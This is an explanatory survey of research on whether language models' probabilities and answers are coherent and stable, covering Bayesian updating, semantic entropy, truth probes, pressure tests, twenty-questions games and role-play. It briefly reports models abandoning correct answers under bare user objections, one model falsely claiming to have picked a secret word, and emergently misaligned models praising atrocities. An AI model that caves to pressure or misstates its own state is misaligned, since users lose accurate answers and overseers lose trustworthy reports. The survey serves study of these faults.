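| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

All the columns except the last are in log-odds. On average, the direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points away from the answers their parts implied. Gemini and GLM had equal average residuals, but GLM's came mostly from noise, so averaging several answers would help GLM more. DeepSeek was almost exact on most items and far off on a few. Its persistent residual is larger than its average residual because squaring gives large deviations more weight.

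The persistent residuals are rough estimates. The 95% interval for Opus runs from 0 to 0.14, so its score of 0.00 doesn't establish that it is more coherent than GPT. Potash could rule out a value of zero only for GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku.

The models made few mistakes on items that stated every number and required only a calculation about one event. They did worst on items that described sources in words such as "usually" and concerned a claim made up of several smaller ones. Longer reasoning didn't help. GPT used about 400 tokens of reasoning per answer and DeepSeek about 16,900. When one wording of a question led a model to reason longer than another, its answers were neither more nor less coherent.

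### Do incoherent answers tend to be wrong?

In every model Potash tested, larger residuals were associated with larger errors. Direct answers with a residual above 0.5 were on average 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth as those with a residual of 0.1 or less. A developer could therefore use residuals to flag doubtful answers without knowing the correct ones.

Part of this link is simple arithmetic. If two answers to the same question are far apart, they can't both be close to the truth:

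size of residual ≤ error of the direct answer + error of the answer from the parts.

If the residual is 0.6, for example, the two errors must add up to at least 0.6, but a developer can't tell from the residual alone which answer is wrong. If a model made all its mistakes in the parts, the developer would learn nothing about its direct answers from the residual. When the residual was above 0.5, the answer from the parts was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% of the time for Haiku.

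A small residual is much weaker evidence that an answer is right. GPT's direct answers were an average of 0.34 from the truth but only 0.08 from what its answers about the parts implied, so most of its errors were consistent with one another. Some of these errors may come from the way Potash scored the items described in words. A model that takes "usually" to mean 80% will be wrong if the hidden figure was 70%, but all its answers about that item can still be consistent.

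Comparisons between models also link coherence to accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the probability that a share's next daily return would fall in various ranges. One model gave 0.4000 for one range, 0.3833 for the adjacent range, and 0.8167 for the two together, although the first two add up to 0.7833. The researchers measured incoherence by the profit that a Dutch book could guarantee against each model's answers.

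By this measure, the least coherent model was almost 100 times as incoherent as the most coherent one, but the models differed little in accuracy, with average Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216. Still, ranking them by coherence and by accuracy gave nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.91). Daily share returns are very hard to predict, so no model had much room to be more accurate than the others. Some of the models may also have seen the actual returns in their training data.

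Fixing an inconsistency can make answers worse. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (Joy, 2026) tested Jev and Laya, two systems that choose among options and return probabilities instead of text. One task was to sort customer requests into 150 types, grouped into ten broad categories. A system can give each type a probability directly, or it can give a probability for each category and for each type within it, and a program can multiply the two. The direct and indirect probabilities often disagreed. Using the indirect ones lowered Jev's accuracy by 22.9 percentage points and raised Laya's by 21.3.

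### Do updates and decisions match stated beliefs?

In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) gave seven models part of a patient's medical record and asked for the probability that the patient had diabetes. Then they revealed the rest of the record and asked again. They also asked how likely the new measurements would be if the patient had diabetes, and how likely if the patient did not.

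Suppose a model starts with a 0.30 probability of diabetes and treats the new measurements as three times as likely with diabetes as without it. The odds should rise from 3:7 to 9:7, a probability of 0.56. If the model answers 0.80, that answer is inconsistent with its other two estimates.

The average squared gap between the stated probability and the one implied by Bayes's theorem was 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B and between 0.11 and 0.25 for the others. A squared gap of 0.25 corresponds to a difference of 0.50, such as that between 0.30 and 0.80. Six of the seven models predicted the diagnosis worse after seeing the whole record. Llama, the smallest open model, was the most consistent, which doesn't fit a simple trend with size. But the researchers had the models reply with a single letter and read the probabilities from that token, a method that made Qwen look much less coherent in Li and colleagues'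 study.

Pal and colleagues also had the models bet on questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. If a model gives an event a 70% chance and the market gives it 80%, the model should bet against the event. No model, in any setting, bet on the side favoured by its stated probability more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models often bet on the wrong side more than half the time. The directions of the bets changed little when the researchers changed what the models were supposed to maximise, so the bets weren't random.

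The models saw the market's probability only when they bet, so they might reasonably have revised their estimates toward it, but this wouldn't justify betting on the other side. A model that moved from 70% to 75% would still be below the market's 80%, and a model that adopted the market's figure would have no reason to bet.

Models that updated more consistently were also more accurate and better calibrated on the diabetes task (rank correlations of 0.96). For betting, the correlations between consistency and calibration ranged from −0.46 to 0.25. With only seven models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.79 in magnitude to be statistically significant, so these results don't show that well-calibrated models bet less consistently. They also provide no evidence that good calibration makes a model's actions match its stated beliefs.

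Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They asked models for the probability of a diagnosis in one conversation and for a decision about the same patient in another, then tested whether the decisions contained information that the stated probabilities left out. For example, a model might give each of 200 patients a 30% chance of having a disease and decide to treat 100 of them. If the 30% includes everything the model has picked up about the disease, the treated and untreated patients should be equally likely to have it. If 40 of the treated patients and 20 of the untreated ones have it, the model's decisions reflected information that its stated probability didn't.

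This test doesn't require any assumption about how much the model values treating the sick or sparing the healthy. But a model that stated random probabilities and made random decisions would pass, so Yamin and colleagues also checked that decisions shifted as the stated probability rose. The models' decisions contained extra information, but only a little in the strongest models. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) also reports that stated probabilities are fairly good measures of belief, especially in highly capable models.

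### Why accurate models can still be inconsistent

Perfectly accurate credences would have to be coherent, but the usual tests of models are much less demanding. A test of accuracy may score only the model's most probable answer. If a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 under one wording of a question about Australia's capital and 0.6 under another, such a test marks it correct both times, although its probabilities conflict.

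Forecasts can be calibrated but inconsistent because calibration is an average over many cases. In a town where it rains on 50 days out of 100, a forecaster says every morning that the chance of rain is 50%. When asked separately for the chance that it stays dry, she says 80% on half the days, and 40 of those 50 days are dry. She says 20% on the other half, and 10 of those 50 days are dry. She is perfectly calibrated on both questions, but each day her two probabilities add up to either 130% or 70% instead of 100%.

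*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) gives a simpler example. A model that gets 60% of its answers right would be calibrated if it claimed 60% confidence in every one, like the forecaster who says "30%" every morning. It would then claim 60% confidence that the capital of Australia is Canberra and, if it answered "Sydney" another time, 60% confidence in that too.

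Matta and colleagues also tested a Qwen model on questions that take two steps, such as where the director of a certain film was born. They compared each question with an easier version that supplied the first answer, such as the director's name. They measured confidence as the share of 16 sampled answers that agreed. A coherent model should never be less confident about the easier version, but the Qwen model was less confident about it for 31% of questions. With only 16 samples, some of these reversals would happen by chance.

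Coherent answers aren't necessarily accurate either, as Cleo's confident forecast about the parcel showed, and they can be useless. Li and colleagues note that if exactly one of three labels applies, a system can pass all their consistency checks by always giving each label a probability of one third.

### What disagreement among answers reveals

When a model doesn't know an answer, it often gives different ones if asked repeatedly. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues (2024) used this to detect guesses with a measure called semantic entropy. A program samples several answers to a question, and another model groups those that mean the same thing, so that "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" count as one answer. The program then calculates

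semantic entropy = −Σ (group's share of the answers) × ln(group's share of the answers).

If ten answers all mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If they split by meaning into groups of five, three and two, it is about 1.03. A developer can have the system decline to answer when the entropy is high.

Agreement among a model's sampled answers can be a much better indicator of correctness than the model's stated confidence. Matta and colleagues compared correct answers with wrong ones in a test of 1,500 factual questions. The correct answer had higher agreement about 83% of the time. Stated confidence was higher for the correct answer only about 56% of the time, barely better than chance, because it was nearly always close to certainty.

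Matta and colleagues note that methods of this kind rely on the assumption that the variety in a model's answers matches its uncertainty about the facts. But that variety depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the program favours likely tokens. At a temperature of zero, it always chooses the most likely one. A model that assigns one answer a probability of 0.55 and another 0.45 would then give the same answer every time and look certain.

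Even at a suitable temperature, the method misses errors that a model repeats. Suppose a model always answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly. It guesses on another 25 and gets 5 of them right. On each of the remaining 15, it has learned a popular misconception and always gives the same wrong answer. Its accuracy is 65%. If semantic entropy catches all the guesses and the system declines to answer those questions, its accuracy on the rest is 80%. But the 15 misconceptions have an entropy of 0, like the 60 answers it always gets right, and taking more samples won't separate them.

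Farquhar and colleagues said from the start that their method doesn't cover errors a model has learned from faulty training data. Krestnikov's small models showed no preference for the truth over a systematic false rule, so training may also fail to remove these errors. Training by majority vote could make the problem worse. The models that learned to give the same answer to every question would have an entropy of 0 while being almost always wrong.

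### Contrast-consistent search

Collin Burns and colleagues (2022) tried to use consistency to find truth inside a model without any labelled examples. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into a pair of opposite statements, such as "Is Paris in France? Yes" and "Is Paris in France? No". It records the model's activations for each, adjusts them to remove the obvious difference between "yes" and "no", and trains a probe to give each statement a probability. The probe learns by minimising

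loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]².

The first part of the loss penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second stops the probe from satisfying the first by always outputting 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, compared with 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.5, and 1.45 for 0.9 and 0.9.

Across several models and datasets, the probes were on average about four percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. This result suggested that researchers might one day learn what a model takes to be true even when its answers are misleading.

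But many features besides truth reverse when a statement is negated. A politician who agrees that taxes are too high would disagree that they aren't. A probe that tracked her opinions, or what most people believe, could therefore have a very low loss.

In 2023 Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and colleagues proved that the problem is much more general. Suppose someone adds the word "banana" to a random half of the questions and "shed" to the rest. A probe can give "yes" a probability of 1 and "no" a probability of 0 whenever it detects "banana", and do the reverse whenever it detects "shed". The two probabilities always add up to 1, so the loss is 0, but the probe has learned nothing about the facts. When the researchers added random words like this, the trained probes often detected the words instead of the answers. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes often tracked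 her opinion.

Truth may often be the most prominent feature in ordinary text, where nobody has deliberately added a distracting feature, but we can't confirm this from the loss in any particular case.

Contrast-consistent search uses the relation between a statement and its negation, and later methods use more than that. Wen and colleagues easily outperformed it by searching for a whole set of mutually supporting labels. The objection still applies to these newer methods, since Canavan and colleagues found labels that followed political leaning instead of accuracy.

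Researchers can also train probes on statements they know to be true or false, as Slocum and colleagues did. The labels rule out features unrelated to the right answer, such as "banana". But a probe could still learn a feature such as "most people would agree with this", which matches the truth on easy questions and differs from it only where most people are wrong.

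## Do a model's answers stay the same over a conversation?

Most of the tests described so far put each question to a model in a fresh conversation. In a longer conversation, each message adds to the context, and the model's answer can change for better or worse reasons. Suppose a model tells a user that a bridge opened in 1932. If the user pastes in a page from the bridge's archive that gives 1934 and the model changes its answer, it has responded to new evidence. If the user only writes "That's wrong" and the model switches to 1934, it has given in to pressure. If nobody mentions the bridge for twenty messages and the model then gives the date as 1931, its answer has drifted for no reason.

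Evidence and pressure can be hard to tell apart, because a user's objection can be evidence that an answer is wrong. Suppose users object to 80% of a model's wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. By Bayes's theorem, a model with a credence of 0.9 in its answer should lower that credence to 0.69 after an objection, and keep the answer. A model that starts at 0.6 should drop to 0.27 and give the answer up. So a sensible model will sometimes change its answer, but it will keep its confident answers more often than its doubtful ones.

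### Standing by an answer

*Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?*, a 2025 NeurIPS paper, calls a model "belief-consistent" if it meets this standard. The standard sets no overall rate for how often a model should back down, since that may depend on the task and the user.

Pal and colleagues ran such a test on seven models, with questions about general facts, graduate-level science, school mathematics and the output of computer code. They challenged every answer with a phrase such as "Your answer to the initial question is incorrect" and recorded whether the model kept its answer. They sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and calculated the rank correlation between a group's confidence and how often the model kept its answers. A correlation of 1 means that the model kept its answers more often in each group than in any group with lower confidence.

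GPT-4o averaged 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. Llama 3.1 8B had the oddest score, −0.89 on general facts, meaning that it gave way more readily when it was more confident. But that score measured confidence by the probability Llama assigned to "T" when asked whether its answer was true. When the researchers instead measured confidence by how many of 100 sampled answers agreed with the first, Llama scored 0.64 on the same questions.

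On average, every model kept its correct answers more often than its wrong ones. GPT-4o kept 77% of its correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 61% and 27%. Gemini's gap is wide partly because of school mathematics, where it made very few mistakes and gave up all of them. The researchers challenged right and wrong answers alike, so their objections gave no evidence of whether an answer was right. Ignoring the objections would have been the best policy, but nothing available to the models showed this.

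Defending answers in line with confidence protects correct answers only if confidence predicts correctness. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) reports that confidence hardly predicted correctness (a correlation of 0.07) in models that reason at length, because the long reasoning made them overconfident. Such a model could be perfectly belief-consistent and still defend its mistakes almost as firmly as its correct answers.

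A model's confidence often declines before its answer changes. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), researchers had models rate their confidence from 0 to 5 during several rounds of persuasion. For answers that eventually changed, confidence started at an average of 4.2 and fell each round until the change. Answers that began with lower confidence changed sooner.

Models can change their answers too rarely as well as too readily. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran et al., 2025) measured models' confidence without leaving them any memory of their first answer, which is impossible with people. It found that Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview became more confident in an answer because they had already chosen it. But the same models gave far more weight to advice that contradicted them than to advice that agreed, a difference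 that Bayes's theorem doesn't support.

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied answers that a model had the knowledge to reject. For example, a model might name Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City, but give a different birthplace when asked separately where she was born. The researchers let three small models continue writing after wrong answers of this kind. The models took back about a quarter of them at best, and in one case fewer than 2%. (Yang and Jia left out models that reason at length, which take back answers often.)

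Yang and Jia also trained a probe on other questions to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. It was poor at identifying the models' mistakes but good at predicting which answers they would take back. When the researchers shifted the models' activations toward what the probe associated with "incorrect", the models took back more than 70% of all their answers, including correct ones. Shifting them the other way nearly eliminated retractions. So the models seem to have treated many of their mistakes as true when they made them. They resemble Jack, who knew that Beatrice Ogden lived in 23-H but couldn't use the information when someone asked who lived there.

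Many of these results come from models released in 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may resist pressure better. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) examines whether models have beliefs like those people refuse to give up because their whole picture of the world depends on them. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 resisted attempts to manipulate them in all five subject areas tested. That is encouraging, but a model that never changed its answers would also pass this test, and it would ignore good evidence such as the page from the bridge's archive.

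### Twenty questions

In the game of twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) argued that a chatbot asked to think of an object doesn't settle on one, but gives answers that fit its earlier ones. If it has said that the object is alive and smaller than a cat, the object could still be a mouse, a robin or a daisy.

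Their evidence comes from the end of the game, when the guesser gives up and the chatbot reveals the object. It might say the object was a mouse. Many chat programs let the user discard that reply and generate another, and this time the chatbot may say it was a robin, which fits the earlier answers equally well. A person who had been thinking of a mouse would say so every time.

*Demystifying the oracle* (2026) compares this to a version of the game that the physicist John Wheeler described. The group secretly agrees not to choose a word, and each person's answer only has to be compatible with the earlier ones. The same thing can happen in other guessing games. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026), GPT-5.1 said it was thinking of a five-letter word with no "A". When the user asked it to be honest, it said that it had stored no word and that its claim to be thinking of one was "role-play".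 This fits Shanahan's argument, but a model's description of its own workings is weak evidence about them.

The regeneration test shows that the chatbot hasn't firmly committed to an object, but it may still lean towards one. If its activations made "mouse" 80% likely from the start, about one in five regenerated answers would still be something else. Shanahan and colleagues also point out that the chatbot could easily commit to an object by writing it down in text that the user can't see. The note has to stay in the context for the rest of the game.

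Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, tested several models on the game. They gave each model ten numbers or ten objects, told it to choose one secretly, and had another model do the guessing. After every answer, they copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy which one it had chosen. The original game then continued without that question.

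This let them separate two faults. A model contradicts itself if its answers can't all be true of one target. It silently changes its target if it names a different one but all its answers are true of both. In the researchers' example, the target changes from an Arctic bear to a panda, and the guesser can't notice.

| Model, without extended reasoning | Numbers: turns on which the target changed | Numbers: games with a contradiction | Objects: turns on which the target changed | Objects: games with a contradiction |
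|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 0% | 23% | 0% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 43% | 11% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38% | 81% | 38% | 41% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 0% | 12% | 3% |

The models changed their target at least once in nearly every game. GPT-4o did so in all of its games without contradicting itself, so a conversation free of contradictions is no evidence that the model had a fixed object in mind. Sampling doesn't explain the changes, because the researchers set the temperature of these models to zero. Extended reasoning didn't reliably reduce the changes. With it, DeepSeek changed its number more often but its object less often.

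Calling this a "change" may be misleading, though. If Shanahan and colleagues are right, the model had no target until the researchers asked for one, and it made up a new answer each time they asked, based on a slightly longer conversation.

Luo and colleagues then tried to correct the fault by training a Qwen model. One method penalised shifts in the probabilities the model gave to the ten numbers. The target then changed on 14% of turns, down from 37%, but the model still contradicted itself in every game. A second method trained the model on its replies when asked to name the target. Contradictions fell from 100% of games to 14%, but the target still changed on 32% of turns, so developers can remove most of the visible contradictions and leave the hidden target changing almost as often as before.

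Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different kind of test in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*. They wrote multiple-choice questions on which every option counts as correct, so a model couldn't appear inconsistent just because it had failed to solve the problem. They then checked whether its choice stayed the same as the context grew. Size alone did not make models more consistent. Further pretraining on computer code and mathematics did, but those models also made more logical errors.

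In twenty questions, a model has to create the secret object during the conversation, whereas it already has information from training about facts such as the capital of Australia. The game is therefore not evidence that a model's answer about Canberra is equally unsettled.

### Favourite animals

Preferences are a less clear case, because training could give a model stable ones. Eric Schwitzgebel, who compares beliefs to personality traits, tried a small test in *Language Models Don't Accurately Describe How They Would Answer* (2025). He asked ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini for their favourite animal, ten times each in fresh conversations, and they chose the octopus 37 times out of 40. (A larger test by Sean Harrington, with 22 models, also found that the octopus was the most common answer, but at only 37%.)

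Schwitzgebel then started twelve new conversations by asking for the models' *second*-favourite animal. They said octopus eleven times. When he next asked for their favourite, they usually chose a crow, a raven or the crow family.

In ten of these conversations, the octopus came second to another animal. Schwitzgebel asked whether the model would have chosen the octopus if he had started by asking for its favourite. ChatGPT, Grok and Claude had all named the octopus every time in the first round, but they all answered no or probably not. ChatGPT's and Grok's estimates of the chance that they would ever name the octopus as their favourite were at or near 0%, and Claude's ranged from 2% to 25%.

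Within each conversation, the answers mostly fit together. A model seems to name the octopus first whether it is asked for its favourite animal or its second favourite, and once it has ranked the octopus second, it has to name a different favourite. The conflict appears only when someone compares two conversations. Schwitzgebel considers whether each conversation might create a separate speaker with its own tastes. He replies that an accurate speaker would then have said that a different speaker, who prefers octopuses, would have answered the other question.

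### Stability as a mark of belief

The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb has proposed that stability is part of what makes something a belief. A common view is that a person believes whatever she gives a high enough credence. Leitgeb's "Humean thesis" adds that her credence must stay high on any supposition she doesn't reject. With t as the threshold for belief, a belief B is stable if

P(B | x) > t for every x that she does not reject.

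Suppose Mira's threshold for belief is 0.8, and she rejects anything with a credence below 0.2. She has a credence of 0.9 both that the museum will open today and that it has a café. Her credence that its staff are on strike is 0.3, so she neither believes nor rejects this. If she supposes that they are on strike, her credence that the museum will open falls to 0.7, which is below the threshold. Her credence that it has a café stays at 0.9, because a strike has no bearing on it. Her belief that the museum will open is therefore more fragile than her belief that it has a café, even though the two were equally strong.

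Leitgeb showed that beliefs that meet his condition are consistent with one another, as long as the threshold is at least one half. Beliefs that merely have high credences needn't be, as the historian's preface illustrates. But Leitgeb's condition is very demanding, because it covers every supposition Mira could form. She has a credence of 0.37 that there is a strike or the museum has no café. On that supposition, her credence that the museum has a café falls to 0.73, so even this belief isn't perfectly stable.

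Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, replaced the all-or-nothing condition with a score between 0 and 1:

stability of B = (number of other non-rejected statements x with P(B | x) > t) / (number of other non-rejected statements).

A belief has a stability of 0.75 if the model doesn't reject 200 other statements and the belief stays above the threshold given 150 of them. In the researchers' example, a model gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. Its belief that Oslo is in Norway is less stable because it hasn't ruled out an incompatible statement.

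To estimate these quantities, they trained probes to sort statements into true, false and neither. They counted a statement as a belief if the probe classified it as true, and as rejected if false. The threshold was the lowest probability of "true" that the probe gave to any of the model's beliefs. To find the probability of B given x, they ran a sentence of the form "Given x, B" through the model and applied a probe.

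The study tested 12 models, with between 3 and 72 billion parameters, on statements about where cities are, what drugs treat and what words mean. Beliefs about cities were the most stable, with a typical average stability of 0.88, compared with 0.71 for drugs and 0.74 for words. Belief strength alone usually accounted for less than half of the variation in stability.

The researchers then paired beliefs of similar strength but different stability. They asked each model whether the statements were true or false, and followed each answer with three objections from a user. After each objection, they measured how far the probability of the model's first answer had moved, up or down. On average, the probability moved more for the less stable belief in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject.

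The difference was typically only one to three percentage points per objection. The 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero in 11 of the 36 combinations and entirely below it in one. The 36 results also aren't independent, since they use the same statements and several models from the same families. Stability and resistance to challenge are probably connected, but only weakly.

It is also unclear what the probes measure. Dies and colleagues describe the probabilities as estimates from a model's activations, not as credences the model is known to have. Many of the "neither" statements are about invented things, such as a city called Norminsk in a place called Jamoates. Part of a stability score may therefore reflect how a probe responds when a familiar fact follows a clause about something invented. The same beliefs tended to be unusually fragile across different models. The models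 might share a structure of related beliefs, or the same sentences might just be hard for the probes to classify. Altering the activations, as Yang and Jia did, would be one way to test whether the models use what the probes detect.

Even a perfect measure of stability wouldn't measure accuracy. Dies and colleagues note that a false belief that survived all counterevidence would get a high stability score.

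### GPT-4o and the Putin essays

A model might also change an answer to fit something it has just written, as dissonance theory predicts people will. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o for this in *Kernels of Selfhood*. They had it write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or a neutral essay about the normal distribution. Then they told it to set the essay aside, draw on its broad knowledge of Putin and the world, and rate him on four seven-point scales. In the first study, of 150 conversations, its ratings were about one standard deviation higher after a favourable essay than after the neutral one, and about one standard deviation lower after a hostile essay.

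The second study had 900 conversations. In half of them, the researchers told GPT-4o that it could choose freely which essay to write, but that one kind would be more useful to them. In the other half, they told it which one to write.

| Average rating of Putin, in standard deviations | Told what to write | Told it could choose |
|---|---|---|
| After an essay for Putin | +0.85 | +1.24 |
| After a neutral essay | −0.10 | +0.01 |
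| After an essay against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

When GPT-4o was offered a choice, the favourable shift relative to the neutral essay rose from 0.95 to 1.24, and the hostile shift rose from 0.81 to 1.09. Another model, Claude 3.5, rated the essays, and differences in quality didn't explain the result. Lehr and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o has something that functions like a human sense of self, because it reacted as if its own choices mattered.

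They also stressed that the effects were far larger than in experiments on people. This comparison means little, because the effects were measured in standard deviations, which depend on the spread of the ratings. In human experiments that spread comes from differences between people, but here it came from repeated answers by a single model.

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the first study three times, adding conversations in which the user supplied the essay. GPT-4o's ratings shifted towards the essay's position whoever had written it. A person who reads someone else's essay has no behaviour of her own to justify, so dissonance isn't needed to explain the shift. Any text in the context can influence what a model writes next. Cummins and colleagues add that models often react strongly to trivial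 changes in wording, and that the effect of offering a choice could be another example.

In *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr and colleagues say they claimed only that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance, not that it is sentient, and they present new data to counter their critics' evidence.

The criticism is convincing about the first study. But the three repetitions didn't vary whether the model had a choice, and the original argument for a sense of self depends on the effect of choice. That effect is still unexplained, though the evidence for it comes from one way of offering a choice and one way of giving an order. The evidence would be stronger if the effect appeared with many different wordings and disappeared when the user wrote the essay. The comparison with people is also complicated, because the large replication of 2024 found that choice made no difference to them. GPT-4o fit the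 textbook account of dissonance better than the students did, perhaps because it was trained on text that included that account.

### Playing a part

Shanahan and colleagues think that everything a chatbot asserts is best understood as role-play. When a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup says that France are the champions, it is, in their view, playing a knowledgeable assistant from the standpoint of 2018. But a user can also ask a model to play Charles Darwin and defend the luminiferous aether, the substance that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light. The same model will deny that the aether exists when it is out of character.

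Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, examined whether playing such a part changes more than the model's words. They used 15 characters, ten historical figures and five typical people of a period. For each, they collected false statements the character would have believed and false statements on the same topics the character would have rejected. They then scored the statements with a probe trained on ordinary facts, on a scale where 0 is the average for falsehoods and 1 is the average for truths.

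Instructions alone made Llama 3.3 70B claim to be the character every time the researchers asked who it was, but they only slightly changed the probe's readings on the facts. The researchers also tried two kinds of further training. One used 300 sample answers in the character's voice. The other, called character training, also taught the model to prefer in-character responses and to describe itself as the character. For comparison, they included a model with "emergent misalignment", broad bad behaviour that develops after training on a narrow set of harmful examples.

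They adapted two tests of belief depth from Slocum and colleagues. In one, they inserted a false claim into the conversation as if the model had said it, then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the other, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim.

| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in probe score for the false claims | Defended the claim when challenged | Reasoned from the claim |
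|---|---|---|---|
| Sample answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

A model trained on sample answers sounded like Darwin but usually abandoned Darwin's mistakes at the first objection. A model given character training defended its character's beliefs slightly more often than the misaligned model defended its false claims, but its probe score rose less than half as much. How firmly a model defends a claim is therefore not a reliable guide to how far its activations have changed.

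The last row isn't fully comparable with the others because the misaligned model's false claims covered different subjects. Its rise of 0.28 is for statements that denied historical atrocities or praised the people responsible for them. Sturgeon and colleagues also accept that their probes might measure how likely or coherent a statement is rather than whether the model takes it to be true. Training a model to talk like Darwin involves many sentences that make the aether a more likely topic, and that alone could account for a rise of 0.05.

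## Does inconsistency show that a language model has no beliefs?

A model that defends the aether when it plays Darwin and denies it in the next conversation might seem to have no opinion about the aether at all. Some people draw a much broader conclusion from inconsistencies like this:

1. Anything that has beliefs is largely consistent.
2. Language models are not largely consistent.
3. So language models have no beliefs.

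Josh Batson, a research scientist at Anthropic, which makes Claude, has compared language models to books. In remarks to MIT Technology Review, repeated in The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"*, he imagines a book in which pizza is the best food on page 5 and pasta is the best on page 17. He suggests that it would make no sense to ask what the book really thinks, because it is a book.

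A book has no beliefs because nothing in it uses its claims to answer a new question or choose an action. This is true whether or not the book contradicts itself. A cookbook that praised pizza on every page would be consistent, but it still wouldn't have an opinion about food. Comparing language models to books therefore counts against models having beliefs only if their answers are like separate pages, with nothing behind them that connects one to another.

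An experiment at Anthropic seems to support this picture. According to The Decoder, Claude uses separate, unconnected mechanisms to know that bananas are yellow and to confirm that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true. If so, the two mechanisms could give conflicting answers, and nothing in the model would resolve the conflict.

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether the colour of a banana is yellow. They expected the model to work out a banana's colour and compare it with the colour in the question, but found no clear evidence that it did. The check seemed to depend on attention heads, which carry information from one word to another. One set responded when the colour and the fruit went together, and another when they clashed, as red and banana do. When the researchers altered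 the heads' input to represent red instead of yellow, the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads helped check whether 18 + 5 = 23, again with no clear sign that the model calculated the sum first.

Claude therefore seems able to check a claim without first producing the answer. Kamath and colleagues call their conclusion preliminary, and they report no case in which checking a fact and recalling it gave contradictory results. People also reach facts in more than one way. In the paper's example, a person can tell that 24 × 4 isn't 1,023,331 without doing the multiplication. Jack could recall Beatrice Ogden's apartment number from her name but not her name from the number, and nobody would conclude from this that he had no beliefs about his neighbours.

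### Conflicting answers from a steady credence

The most capable models rarely contradict themselves when researchers repeat a clear factual question, so it is doubtful that they are largely inconsistent. When a model does give conflicting answers, those answers may all reflect a single degree of belief.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose a way to measure a model's credence in a claim P. They ask "Is it the case that P?" and compare the probabilities of the possible replies:

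credence in P = P(assent) / [P(assent) + P(dissent)].

Assent includes every way of saying yes, such as "yeah" or "indeed", and dissent includes every way of saying no. Suppose a model assigns a total probability of 0.60 to assenting replies, 0.15 to dissenting ones, and 0.25 to replies that avoid the question. Its credence is the share of assent among replies that take a side, which is 0.60/0.75, or 0.80. If a program samples replies at random, about one in five of those that take a side will be a "no", although the credence never changes. A person who was 80% confident would probably say "I think so" every time, and so would look more consistent than the model.

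Sampling doesn't explain every inconsistency, because a model's probabilities for a claim and its negation often don't add up to 1. Hofweber and colleagues regard this as a fault in the model's credences rather than as evidence that it has none. They acknowledge that their measure wouldn't work for a model that lies, because it relies on the model's answers.

### What people do about contradictions

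David Lewis had three incompatible beliefs about Princeton, so a believer's beliefs can contradict each other. Perhaps the important difference between believers and systems without beliefs is what they do when they notice a contradiction. On Bergamaschi Ganapini's account, a believer feels pressure to remove it.

The evidence that models respond to such pressure is mixed. The small models that Yang and Jia studied seldom retracted answers they knew enough to reject, while models that reason at length often retract answers. But a model that withdraws a claim after a user objects may be responding to the objection rather than to the contradiction. It is also unclear whether a model could feel distress, the other reaction that Bergamaschi Ganapini accepts.

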